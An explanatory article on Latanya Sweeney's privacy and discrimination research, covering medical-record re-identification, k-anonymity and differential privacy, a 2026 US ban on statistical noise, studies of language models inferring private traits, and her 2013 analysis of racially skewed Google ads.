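# Latanya Sweeney on re-identification, algorithmic discrimination and technology design as policy

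## Sweeney's career and the re-identification of medical records

Latanya Sweeney is an American computer scientist who works on privacy, discrimination and the public effects of technology. She became known for attaching names to supposedly anonymous medical records, for helping to define k-anonymity (a table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying attributes in it appears in at least k records), and for measuring racial disparities in the ads Google delivered. She has an undergraduate degree from Harvard, and in 2001 she became the first Black woman to earn a PhD in computer science from MIT. According to *Long Bio*, the biography on her website, she taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1998 to 2011 before joining the Harvard faculty. She founded Harvard's Data Privacy Lab and Public Interest Tech Lab, and is a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission.

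Harvard's web pages are inconsistent about Sweeney's present position. The Shorenstein Center's *Latanya Sweeney* page describes her as a former professor who held the Daniel Paul chair at the Kennedy School "until 2026", but in August 2026 the *Latanya Sweeney* pages of the Harvard Kennedy School and the Harvard IQSS still listed her in the chair. The Shorenstein page is more believable because somebody had to edit it to add an end date, while the other two carry nearly the same text in the present tense and look like older copies. She also stepped down in 2026 after ten years as a faculty dean of Currier House, an undergraduate residence, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Deming appoints new faculty deans for Currier House*. "Former Harvard professor" is therefore the best description, though none of these pages gives a reason for the change or names a new post.

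### The Weld case

Sweeney's work on privacy starts from a practice that was standard in the 1990s and is still common. When a hospital or state agency wants to share records about people without exposing them, it deletes names, addresses, phone numbers and other direct identifiers. The resulting records are called de-identified data. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) distinguished de-identified data from anonymous data. She defined data as anonymous only if nobody can link or manipulate them to identify a person with confidence. Many people took de-identified data to be anonymous, which she considered a mistake.

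In 1997 Sweeney learned that Massachusetts planned to share medical information about state employees widely. The file had no names in it, but each record kept the patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code (the US postal code). None of these identifies a person on its own, since thousands of people live in a typical ZIP code and half of them are women, but a combination can. In one of her examples, a table of twelve patients includes six white patients and five women, but only one white woman. A set of attributes that can single a person out in combination is called a quasi-identifier. Sweeney became known for the one made up of birth date, sex and ZIP code.

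Re-identification means attaching a name to a de-identified record. To do this using quasi-identifiers, a searcher needs a second dataset that lists the same attributes with names. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which came on two diskettes and covered 54,805 registered voters. The governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge, and his birth date and address were public knowledge. As Sweeney recounts in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), his combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code occurred once in the voter list and once in the medical file, which linked his name to a set of diagnoses and prescriptions.

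### How many people three facts single out

To see whether Weld's case was unusual, Sweeney used summary tables from the 1990 census to estimate how many Americans probably had a unique combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code. The result was 216 million out of 248 million, or 87%. The share fell to 53% when she used town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% when she used county.

A short calculation makes Sweeney's 87% figure less surprising. She allowed for 365 birthdays, two sexes and a 78-year lifetime, which gives 365 × 2 × 78 = 56,940 combinations. She put the average ZIP code at about 25,000 people, less than half the number of combinations. If each person were equally likely to have any combination, the chance that none of the other 24,999 people shared a given person's combination would be (1 − 1/56,940)^24,999, or about 64%. The mathematician John Cook got the same result from her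 numbers. This is not an estimate for the country, because real populations are unevenly distributed by age and ZIP codes vary enormously in size, but it shows why a majority of people could be unique on birth date, sex and ZIP code.

A more careful count also fell well short of 87%. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) used the 2000 census counts of males and females of each age in every ZIP area. The census does not publish birthdays, so he assumed that births fall evenly through the year. If n people share a sex, a birth year and a ZIP area, the expected number who share their birthday with no one else in the group is n × (364/365)^(n−1). For a group of 160, that is about 103 people. Adding up all the groups, Golle found that 63% of Americans were unique in 2000, and 61% in 1990, the year for which Sweeney had reported 87%.

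Golle could not explain the gap because Sweeney's paper did not give enough detail about her method. He guessed that the 1990 data were too coarse, because the full census count was not available by ZIP code and the smaller sample that was available grouped ages together. Sweeney's tables did sort people into only eight age bands, which fits his guess. At county level, where ZIP codes are not an issue, the two estimates are close (18% and 14.8%). Golle's number is safer to quote because he published every step and anyone can repeat the calculation. The policy lesson hardly depends on which estimate is right, since a data release that exposes six people in ten is no more acceptable than one that exposes nearly nine.

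Golle's results for less precise birth dates were more useful for policy. When he replaced the full date with the month and year of birth, the share of people who were unique within their ZIP area dropped from 63% to 4.2%. With the year alone, it dropped to 0.2%.

### What HIPAA took from the case

News of the Weld match reached Washington while officials were working out the privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The HIPAA Privacy Rule governs how doctors, hospitals and insurers may share patient information. Sweeney says her experiment had a dramatic effect on the rule's design, and its preamble mentions her by name.

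Her influence is easiest to see in a provision called Safe Harbor, which sets out one way to release medical data publicly. The data may not include names, addresses or Social Security numbers. Dates may show only the year. A ZIP code may show only its first three digits, and only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover; otherwise zeros must replace them. Of the three attributes that identified Weld, the rule leaves sex unchanged and makes birth date and ZIP code less precise. By the same rough arithmetic as before, two sexes and 78 birth years make 156 combinations, so even in the smallest area the rule allows, about 128 people would share each one on average.

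### The objection that Weld was a special case

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, argued in 2012 that people had drawn more from the Weld case than it supported. Weld was a public figure, so a searcher could know from the news that he had a hospital record. The voter list also left out Cambridge residents who had not registered. An unregistered man could have had the same birth date and ZIP code as a man on the list, so a single match among voters did not prove that no one else in the city matched.

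The objection about the voter list is correct in general but matters less for Weld. He was a state employee, so the file could be expected to include him. If exactly one record fitted him, the number of unregistered men in Cambridge made no difference, because another patient with the same details would have appeared as a second record. An ordinary voter, by contrast, may never have been in the file, and the matching record may belong to a neighbor who does not vote. But this defense of the Weld match depends on his being well known, which critics had also objected to.

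Sweeney replied sharply to Barth-Jones and to the legal scholar Jane Yakowitz, who had argued that earlier claims of re-identification were overstated. She wrote that their accounts were "distorted to the point of being inaccurate" but did not say which details she meant. Her experiments on people other than governors are a better response to their argument.

### Washington State and the Personal Genome Project

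Anyone could pay Washington State $50 for a file of nearly every hospital stay in the state in 2011. The file had 648,384 records with 88 fields each, including diagnoses, charges, age in months and five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney collected local newspaper stories from the same year that mentioned a hospitalization. In them she found 81 identifiable people treated in the state, most of them hurt in road accidents or assaults. She then checked whether each person's details in the press, supplemented from public records, matched exactly one hospital record.

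Of the 81 people, 35 (43%) fitted exactly one record, ten fitted two, 11 fitted three or more, and 25 fitted none. Ten of the 35 matched records included sensitive information that had little to do with the accident, such as a venereal disease or a drug or alcohol problem. A temporary worker with no technical training solved five cases in two days that exact matching had failed to solve.

A Bloomberg reporter picked 14 of the 35 matches to follow up and reached eight people, who all confirmed that the record was theirs. This is good evidence for those eight matches, but the paper's summary incorrectly describes all the matches as independently verified. The 43% rate is for people whose injuries were reported in the newspaper, and the rate for all patients could be quite different. The paper appeared in *Technology Science*, a journal that Sweeney edited, though she took no part in its review.

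Still, the test shows that celebrities are not the only people at risk, and Chief Healthcare Executive's *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy, One State at a Time* presents it as an answer to the claim that they are. The test also largely avoids the problem of the incomplete list, because a file of nearly all hospital stays should contain anyone the press reports as hospitalized. A searcher does need to know already that someone was in the hospital. Sweeney responds that many people have this knowledge, including employers who grant sick leave, lenders who are told that illness is the reason for a late payment, and friends and relatives.

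Washington changed its policy after seeing the results. It now offers summary tables to everyone, a reduced file to buyers who sign an agreement, and the full set of fields only to applicants who pass a review. Researchers later repeated the exercise with hospital data from Maine and Vermont in *Risks to Patient Privacy*.

Sweeney's team ran a test closer to the original Weld method on profiles from the Personal Genome Project. Volunteers in the project publish their DNA data and health histories, and many had left out their names. Schneier (2013) summarized the results in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*. Of the 1,130 profiles the team reviewed, 579 included a birth date, sex and ZIP code. Using voter lists and other public records, the team matched names to 241 of those (42%). The project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, counting nicknames and variant first names as matches.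 AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's lab, gives the accuracy as 84% to 97%.

Forty-two percent is well below Sweeney's 87% and Golle's 63%, but some shortfall is expected, because those estimates count people who are unique in the whole population, while a successful match also needs a public list that includes the person. Barth-Jones was therefore right that gaps in the lists matter. They greatly reduce the number of people a searcher can name and probably account for some of the wrong names, but 241 volunteers were still found.

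### How large the risk is under current rules

Neither the volunteers' profiles nor the Washington hospital file would have passed Safe Harbor. The profiles showed full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes. The hospital file showed five-digit ZIP codes, ages in months and the month of discharge, and Sweeney acknowledges that these details helped her. Because the profiles fell short of Safe Harbor, the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* called her genome study important but declined to treat it as an indictment of de-identification itself.

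Khaled El Emam and colleagues had made a broader version of that case in a 2011 review of published attacks. As Sweeney relates it, they found only 14 attacks and set aside 11 as demonstrations of a risk in which nobody verified an identification. Two of the remaining three involved data that did not meet the HIPAA standard. The last used data that did, and the risk of re-identification was very low. Golle's figures also support the case, since they show that far fewer people are unique when the data include only the year of birth instead of the full date.

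Sweeney had three answers. The first concerns the single HIPAA-compliant study. She says its researchers repeated her Weld method on data that the government had redacted to guard against that method, so it predictably failed. A different approach might have done better, such as her own use of newspaper stories in Washington.

She also argued that the number of published attacks is a poor measure of re-identification risk when so few could be published. More than 20 academic publications turned down the Weld example and related analyses. Computer science journals wanted a technical fix included, and health policy journals feared that the results would discourage data sharing. In an Illinois case over cancer records, the state health department confirmed that she had correctly identified children from the type of cancer, ZIP code and date of diagnosis, and the court then sealed her method.

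Her third answer is that HIPAA does not bind states when they collect and hand out hospital data. When Sweeney wrote, 33 states were selling or sharing this data, and only three of them met the HIPAA standard.

The third answer is the strongest, and it is compatible with what her critics found. The risk can be low for data that meet Safe Harbor and much higher for the many files that do not have to meet it. Her point about the failed study is fair, since one negative result can prove only so much, but the Washington and genome tests cannot show that Safe Harbor data are easy to re-identify, because neither used such data. Neither side has much evidence of actual harm. Sweeney found no reported privacy violation from any state database, but she added that patients mostly do not know these files exist and so could not trace a lost job or a refused loan back to one.

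Sweeney did not conclude that states should stop sharing hospital files, which have supported research on patient safety and motorcycle helmet laws, among other things. She compared the situation to the early history of encryption, when people published ways to break the leading scheme and others kept building better ones until the schemes were strong. In her view, declaring anonymization either hopeless or good enough removes the reason to adopt better tools, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can change a result.

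### Language models and inferred traits

Safe Harbor suits data in columns, where someone can find the birth dates and reduce them to years. Photographs, calendars and years of online comments have no such column, and until recently a person needed a long time to go through them. Language models can do it in minutes, and several studies from 2026 examine how much they can infer.

*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) used machine learning to predict sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. It concludes that ordinary writing carries unintended cues to the writer's identity, and that a model can outperform human intuition by detecting faint correlations across millions of examples. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), a benchmark of invented social media users, is closer to Sweeney's idea of linkage. Each user has a hidden profile of 28 attributes and ten posts that reveal parts of it. In the hardest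 cases, the model has to combine clues from different posts, such as a commuter station, a street scene and a daily routine. Because a language model wrote the profiles and planted the clues, performance on the benchmark is only a loose guide to performance on real accounts.

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See, which 465 US adults ran on their own phones. With the owner's permission, the app sent contacts, calendar entries, the current location and ten photos to two freely available Llama models from 2024, which tried to infer private facts about the owner. Each participant then rated five inferences. Participants judged 48.8% accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. About a quarter of the inferences concerned location, 17% finances, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5%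 religion and 1.4% sexual orientation. The model inferred from one participant's phone data a diagnosis of attention deficit disorder and the name of the medication.

The accuracy figure is less reliable than it looks. Only the participants judged whether the inferences were correct, and the software showed them those it rated most likely to be sensitive, specific and correct. Nearly a quarter were of the form "you or someone close to you", which is easier to get right. Wrong guesses about income were common, partly because the models treated people in a rich area as rich. But Radway and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound, since an advertising company would have more data, computing power and better models. That seems right, and the models they used were already old when the study came out.

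Priva-See did not re-identify anyone in Sweeney's sense, because the app ran on a known person's phone. But 1.9% of the inferences contained an exact address, and 2.3% contained the name of the user, a friend or a relative. Removing the name field would not be enough to de-identify such a collection, just as it was not enough for the medical records Sweeney re-identified in 1997.

After seeing the inferences, participants felt less comfortable granting access to all four kinds of data that the researchers asked about, especially photos, and 52% said they would handle permissions differently in future. Participants were stating their intentions to researchers who plainly cared about privacy, and Radway and colleagues concede that some may have exaggerated their concern.

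## k-anonymity and the methods that challenged it

Sweeney could identify Governor Weld's record in the Massachusetts medical file because only one record matched his birth date, sex and ZIP code. In a k-anonymous file, at least k records would have matched, so she could not have picked out his from those three details.

Several people share the credit for k-anonymity. Tore Dalenius, a Swedish statistician, introduced the term quasi-identifier in a 1986 article on finding people in anonymous census records. Pierangela Samarati, an Italian computer scientist, and Sweeney named k-anonymity in their 1998 paper *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*. Samarati published a fuller treatment alone in 2001. Sweeney published two papers of her own in 2002, one on the model and the attacks against it and one on algorithms. Writers often cite only the 2002 paper on the model, which unfairly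 leaves out Samarati.

### The definition and an example

A table is k-anonymous with respect to a set of columns, called the quasi-identifier, if every combination of values that occurs in those columns occurs in at least k rows. A searcher who knows only a person's values in those columns then has at most a 1-in-k chance of picking that person's row. The definition places no condition on the other columns, such as the diagnosis, so the data holder has to guess correctly which columns a searcher could look up elsewhere.

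Suppose a clinic wants to release the records of seven patients. It has already deleted their names, and the numbers are only for reference.

| Patient | Birth date | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feb 14, 1961 | M | 02138 | HIV |
| 2 | Sep 9, 1964 | M | 02139 | HIV |
| 3 | May 2, 1972 | F | 02138 | Broken wrist |
| 4 | Nov 30, 1977 | F | 02139 | Depression |
| 5 | Jan 21, 1983 | F | 02141 | Asthma |
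| 6 | Jul 17, 1988 | F | 02142 | Diabetes |
| 7 | Oct 5, 1931 | M | 02140 | Stroke |

Every row is unique, so k is 1. To reach k = 2, the clinic can generalize values (replace them with broader ones) or suppress them (delete them). Replacing birth dates with decades is not enough, because patients 1 and 2 still have different ZIP codes. Dropping the last digit of the ZIP code makes the rows match for patients 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. Patient 7 still matches nobody. The clinic would have to generalize everyone else's data much further to give him a match, so it deletes his row.

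| Birth decade | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | M | 0213* | HIV |
| 1960s | M | 0213* | HIV |
| 1970s | F | 0213* | Broken wrist |
| 1970s | F | 0213* | Depression |
| 1980s | F | 0214* | Asthma |
| 1980s | F | 0214* | Diabetes |

A researcher can no longer compare neighboring ZIP codes or narrow an age to a range of less than ten years. The only stroke case and the oldest patient are also gone. Angiuli, Blitzstein and Waldo pointed out in *How to De-Identify Your Data* (2015) that suppression tends to remove unusual people, so it can bias a dataset as well as shrink it.

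### How Datafly decides what to generalize

Sweeney developed a program called Datafly in 1997 and 1998 to do this automatically for medical data. The data holder chooses k, names the quasi-identifier columns and supplies a ladder of broader values for each one, such as full date, year, decade. Datafly then works as follows:

1. Count how many rows have each combination of quasi-identifier values.
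2. Add up the rows whose combination occurs fewer than k times. If there are more than k such rows, go to step 3. Otherwise go to step 4.
3. Find the column with the most distinct values, move the whole column one rung up its ladder, and return to step 1.
4. Delete the rows that are still too rare and release the rest.

The clinic's table starts with seven distinct birth dates, five ZIP codes and two sexes. Datafly generalizes the column with the most distinct values, so it first turns the birth dates into years. All seven years differ, so it generalizes them again, into four decades. ZIP code now has the most distinct values, and Datafly removes a digit from each ZIP code. Only patient 7 is then left without a match, and Datafly deletes that row because it can delete up to two.

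The rule is fast, but Datafly can distort data more than necessary, as Sweeney conceded in 2002. The column with the most distinct values may not be the one that makes rows distinguishable, and Datafly generalizes the whole column even if only a few rows need it. The clinic could have published "1961–64" instead of "1960s" for the two men and still had a 2-anonymous table.

Finding the least lossy table is much harder. If the clinic may blank out any individual cell, its 21 quasi-identifier cells allow 2^21 patterns, or about 2.1 million, and each additional patient multiplies that by eight. Adam Meyerson and Ryan Williams proved in 2004 that finding the pattern with the fewest blanks is NP-hard. An algorithm that did it quickly for every table could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof concerns the worst case, however,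 and in 2005 Roberto Bayardo and Rakesh Agrawal published an algorithm that found optimal solutions for real census data under two measures of loss.

### What a searcher can still learn

The clinic's 2-anonymous table protects some patients badly. A neighbor of patient 1 knows that he is a man born in 1961, lives in ZIP code 02138 and went to the clinic. The neighbor cannot tell which of the first two rows is his, but both list HIV as the diagnosis, so the neighbor learns that patient 1 has HIV.

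Patient 4 is in a group with two diagnoses, a broken wrist and depression. But a colleague who sees her every day knows she never wore a cast, and so learns that she has depression.

Combining releases can also reveal a diagnosis, without any such knowledge. Suppose the clinic publishes a second table for a study of neighborhoods, without age or sex but with the full ZIP code wherever two patients share it. One patient in 02138 has HIV and the other has a broken wrist, one in 02139 has HIV and the other has depression, and the three in 0214* have asthma, diabetes and a stroke. This table is 2-anonymous too. A searcher who knows patient 4's age, sex and address finds "broken wrist or depression" in one table and "HIV or depression" in the other, and can conclude that patient 4 has depression. Sweeney described this kind of attack in 2002 and advised data holders to count every column they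 had already released as part of the quasi-identifier for later releases. Her advice works for a single careful clinic, but two hospitals that treat the same patient may not know about each other's releases.

In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity to deal with groups whose members all share a diagnosis. Each group must contain at least l "well-represented" sensitive values, which in the simplest version means l different ones. The group of two men with HIV fails this test for l = 2. The clinic could merge them with the two women in 0213* by removing sex and giving the birth years as 1960–79. The neighbor would then be unsure of patient 1's diagnosis, but would put the chance of HIV at one in two, compared with two in seven for the clinic as a whole.

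Different diagnoses can also be too similar to protect patients much. A group with three kinds of cancer is 3-diverse, yet everyone in it has cancer. Patient 4's group was 2-diverse from the start, but this did not protect her from her colleague. In 2007, Ninghui Li and colleagues responded with t-closeness, which requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. This fixes the one-in-two problem but makes the data much less useful, because it obscures differences in disease between ages and places, which researchers often want to study.

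Aloni Cohen found a more general flaw in 2022. Many of these algorithms generalize no more than they have to, and an attacker who knows this can sometimes work backward to the original values. Cohen also used LinkedIn to name three students in a k-anonymized dataset from edX, an online course provider.

### Netflix and data with thousands of columns

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million movie ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their algorithm compared a few known ratings and approximate dates with every record, giving more weight to rarely rated movies. It accepted the best match only if that record scored much higher than the second-best.

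Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov also applied the method to the public reviews of about 50 users of the movie site IMDb and found two strong matches. Neither person confirmed the match, so the evidence for these two identifications is weaker than the evidence that records were easy to single out. Still, one match scored 28 standard deviations above the next candidate, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

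Netflix had not k-anonymized the data, and doing so would have removed ratings that its contest depended on. A friend or coworker might know what someone thought of any of the 17,770 movies, so every movie is part of the quasi-identifier. Even 19 yes-or-no columns allow 524,288 combinations, more than the number of subscribers in the data. To make even pairs of subscribers identical, Netflix would have had to delete most of the ratings on which they differed. Charu Aggarwal had made the general argument in 2005 about data with many columns, and it applies equally to location histories and long medical records.

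### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith took a different approach in 2006. They put the condition on the procedure that produces the output. A randomized procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and when ε is 1 it is about 2.7. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

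One person can change a count by at most one, so a standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1, the noise shifts the count by more than 3 in either direction about 5% of the time. Noise of that size would make the clinic's count of two HIV patients nearly useless, but it would be negligible in a count of 20,000.

This guarantee holds whatever the searcher already knows, so no one has to guess which columns a searcher can look up. It weakens predictably with each release, because the values of ε add. Two releases at ε = 1 are together at least as private as one at ε = 2, whereas two 2-anonymous tables were enough to expose patient 4. The guarantee does not prevent people from drawing conclusions from general facts. If a study finds that smokers in a town often get lung cancer, a smoker's insurer learns something about that smoker, even if the smoker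 took no part in the study.

Someone also has to choose ε, and a large value guarantees little privacy. For the population tables used to draw voting districts after the 2020 census, the Census Bureau chose 17.14, which in the worst case allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 28 million. The bureau divided this total among many statistics, each of which had stronger protection, but the overall guarantee was still weak.

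Many census data users thought even this was too much noise. Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested an early version in 2021 and found that it tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. The bureau reduced the noise before the final release. The bureau had reconstructed individual records from its 2010 tables and reported that it could correctly name 17% of the population. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper questioned whether this threat justified adding any noise, arguing that random guessing would produce much of the reconstruction's apparent success.

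k-anonymity has practical advantages that help explain why people still use it. It produces actual records, which researchers can analyze with ordinary software, and the values that survive are true. Hospital managers can understand it without learning probability theory. Similar thresholds are common elsewhere: the agency that runs Medicare forbids users of its data to publish counts of one to ten patients. The website Have I Been Pwned uses the idea to check for leaked passwords. A user's browser sends only the first five characters of a scrambled version of the password, which hundreds of leaked passwords share.

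K-anonymity can be a sensible choice for a table with few columns that is shared with researchers who have signed an agreement, but it is a poor choice for detailed data that anyone can download. Differential privacy is much better suited to publishing many statistics about the same people.

### The 2026 ban on noise in US statistics

The US government has since ruled out differential privacy for some of its most important statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, prohibits adding noise to any statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP. The order makes "coarsening" the preferred way to protect confidentiality. Coarsening is another name for generalization and includes rounding, grouping and ranges. The agencies may suppress values only as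 a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

The order thus leaves the agencies with the two tools of k-anonymity, but it does not set a value of k or any other measure of how much protection is enough. Existing confidentiality laws still apply. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau interprets the ban as also covering synthetic data and record swapping. Statistics already published are exempt. So are papers by the bureau's staff and reports by outside researchers in its secure data centers, if they carry a disclaimer.

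The stated reason is accuracy. The order makes accurate and objective information a primary objective and declares noise inconsistent with department policy, but gives no argument for this. The Census Bureau adds that noise had led to concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Kenny's results suggest that those concerns have some basis for small areas. They have less basis for large ones, and Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) points out that the 2020 state population totals had no noise. Coarsening and suppression also reduce accuracy in a broader sense, since users have to guess the missing numbers they need.

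Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists attacked the order in July. In *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), they argue that it will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. They point out that it bans much more than differential privacy, including the record swapping the bureau had used in the census since 1990 and the noise it had added to its workforce indicators since 2002.

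Their main example shows how published totals can reveal confidential figures. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide each company's number of employees, the bureau publishes only totals that cover two companies. Say the brewery and bottler have 12 and 5 employees in North Bend, and 20 and 9 in South Bend. The totals are then 17 and 29 for the towns, 32 for brewing and 14 for bottling. No one can calculate any company's exact size from these four totals alone. But the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. If the bureau also publishes a total for publicly owned companies (21), anyone can calculate that the North Bend brewery has (32 + 21 − 29) / 2 = 12 employees.

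The bureau could avoid this by withholding the fifth total, but it would have to check every new number against all the others, and users would get fewer numbers. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool does not make this trade-off go away. This is the strongest argument against the order, because it holds even for people who think the 2020 census had too much noise.

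Dwork and colleagues also accuse the department of skipping legally required procedures and acting for political reasons. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that with differential privacy "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asks about citizenship. The order does not mention citizenship, and what one influential group wanted may or may not have been the department's motive. Hardy (2026) noted in *Counted*, the transcript of a Harvard panel on October 1, that the White House budget office was reviewing a proposal to add a citizenship question to the 2030 census.

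The agencies are already carrying out the order. BEA was about to start adding noise but switched to grouping and rounding, which it says allow it to publish more data while protecting companies. That is a point in the order's favor, though BEA does not say whether noise would have allowed it to publish even more.

The order was more disruptive for the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it had no release date for the 2025 one-year estimates, which usually come out in September, because it was still assessing the order's impact. The estimates came out on October 29 and were the survey's first release under the new policy, according to CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) gave January 2027 as its target for releasing the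 five-year estimates.

The survey will switch to the permitted methods gradually, by 2029. The 2030 census is a harder problem because it covers everyone and reports on very small areas. The Census Bureau plans to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 and ask for public comment before choosing a method.

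## The 2013 study of racial discrimination in Google ads

Sweeney's study of online advertising began when a colleague, Adam Tanner, came to her office and typed her name into a search engine to find one of her old papers. An ad appeared with the heading "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" She had no arrest record. She clicked on the ad, paid the fee and found that the advertiser, a seller of background reports called Instant Checkmate, had no arrest record for anyone with her name. When Tanner searched for his own name, the same company's ad offered background information about him but did not mention arrest.

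After hours of trying other names, Tanner concluded that the arrest ads appeared more often for Black-sounding names. On the study's web page, Sweeney writes that she did not believe him and set out to test the idea properly. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) became one of the best-known studies of algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system produces worse treatment or outcomes for a social group, whether or not anyone intended it.

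### How Google chose an ad

An advertiser gives Google a list of search terms, one or more ad texts, and a bid, the amount it will pay for a click. When someone searches for one of those terms, Google holds an instant auction among the matching ads that takes into account the bids and a quality score, which depends partly on how each ad has performed before. Google also supplies ads to other websites, such as reuters.com, and shares the payment with them. The platform's automated choice of which ad to show is called ad delivery, as distinct from the advertiser's targeting.

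Instant Checkmate bid on the exact first and last names of real people. An advertiser can supply several versions of an ad for the same name, such as one with "Arrested?" and one with a neutral "Located". Google first shows each version equally often, then gradually favors the one that attracts more clicks. The wording that appears beside a name can therefore depend on the advertiser, Google's software and what earlier readers clicked.

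### The names and the searches

Sweeney used first names as a stand-in for race. She took them from two earlier studies that had used birth records to identify the names most distinctive of Black or white babies. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had used Massachusetts births from the 1970s, and Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had used California births from 1961 to 2000. Sweeney added Latanya and Latisha, for a total of 63 first names. She later dropped Diamond because her searches for it did not return usable names of people.

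To find real people with these first names, she searched Google for each name with a degree such as PhD or MD, and looked it up on PeekYou, a site that indexes people's social media accounts and blogs. This produced 2,184 full names, 835 with Black-identifying first names and 1,349 with white-identifying ones. First names seemed to be a good guide to race. Among the people whose race she could judge from a photograph, 88% of those with Black-identifying names appeared to be Black and 96% of those with white-identifying names appeared to be white. For Jamal and Leroy, the share who appeared to be Black was only about half.

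Between September 24 and October 23, 2012, Sweeney searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, clearing the browser's cookies each time. She recorded 5,337 ads, 78% of them for public records about the person. Instant Checkmate had the most ads, and only its ads contained the word "arrest", although its main competitors also sold criminal histories. She therefore mainly compared Instant Checkmate ads that suggested an arrest with those that did not.

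### The gap between Black and white names

On Reuters, 291 of the 488 Instant Checkmate ads for Black-identifying names mentioned arrest (60%), compared with 308 of the 638 for white-identifying names (48%). The widely quoted finding that a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to get an arrest ad comes from dividing 60 by 48. The unrounded percentages give about 24%. Both figures apply only to searches that produced an Instant Checkmate ad.

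Sweeney used a chi-square test to check whether chance could explain the gap. If race made no difference, both groups should have had the overall arrest-ad rate of 53%. That would mean about 260 arrest ads for Black-identifying names, but there were 31 more. The test combines the differences between expected and actual counts into one number, here 14.32. If there were no real difference, a value that large would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

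She also applied a benchmark from employment law, the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favorable outcomes divided by another's. US employment guidance treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. Counting a neutral ad as the favorable outcome, she divided 40% by 52% and got 77%. This was only an analogy, since no employer was selecting anyone, and the result was close to the 80% threshold. Dividing the rates of arrest ads instead (48% by 60%) gives 80%, or 81% without rounding.

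| Instant Checkmate ads | Suggesting arrest, Black-identifying names | Suggesting arrest, white-identifying names | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, all names | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) | 14.3 |
| Reuters, professionals | 136 of 217 (63%) | 178 of 382 (47%) | 14.3 |
| Reuters, other web users | 155 of 271 (57%) | 130 of 256 (51%) | 2.2 |
| Google, all names | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) | 7.7 |

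Sweeney did not report a test for the "other web users" row; the 2.2 is calculated from her counts. It is below 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the gap is clear among people with professional degrees but not among other web users alone. But the two gaps do not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the pattern was limited to professionals.

### How well the statistics hold up

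The chi-square test treats every ad as an independent observation, but ads for people with the same first name tended to be alike. On Reuters, 81% of the ads for Dustin, a white-identifying name, were arrest ads, and Dustin accounts for 38 of the 308 arrest ads for white-identifying names. For Imani, a Black-identifying name, 75% of the ads were neutral, though there were only eight. With this much variation between names, the 1,126 ads contain less information than 1,126 independent observations would.

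A fairer test, which Sweeney did not run but her published counts allow, treats the 62 first names as the units. If each name counts equally, the average share of ads mentioning arrest is 59% for black-identifying names and 47% for white-identifying names, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 200 tries. If names are weighted by their number of ads, the figure is about once in 30. The Reuters result is statistically significant either way, but the evidence is much weaker than odds of one in a thousand would suggest.

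The Google result is more fragile. Only 13 ads for white-identifying names were neutral, and five of those were for people called Jill. Without the ads for Jills, the chi-square value falls from 7.7 to 1.8, which is not significant. The 40% adverse impact ratio that Sweeney reported for Google looks dramatic mainly because neutral ads were rare for everyone.

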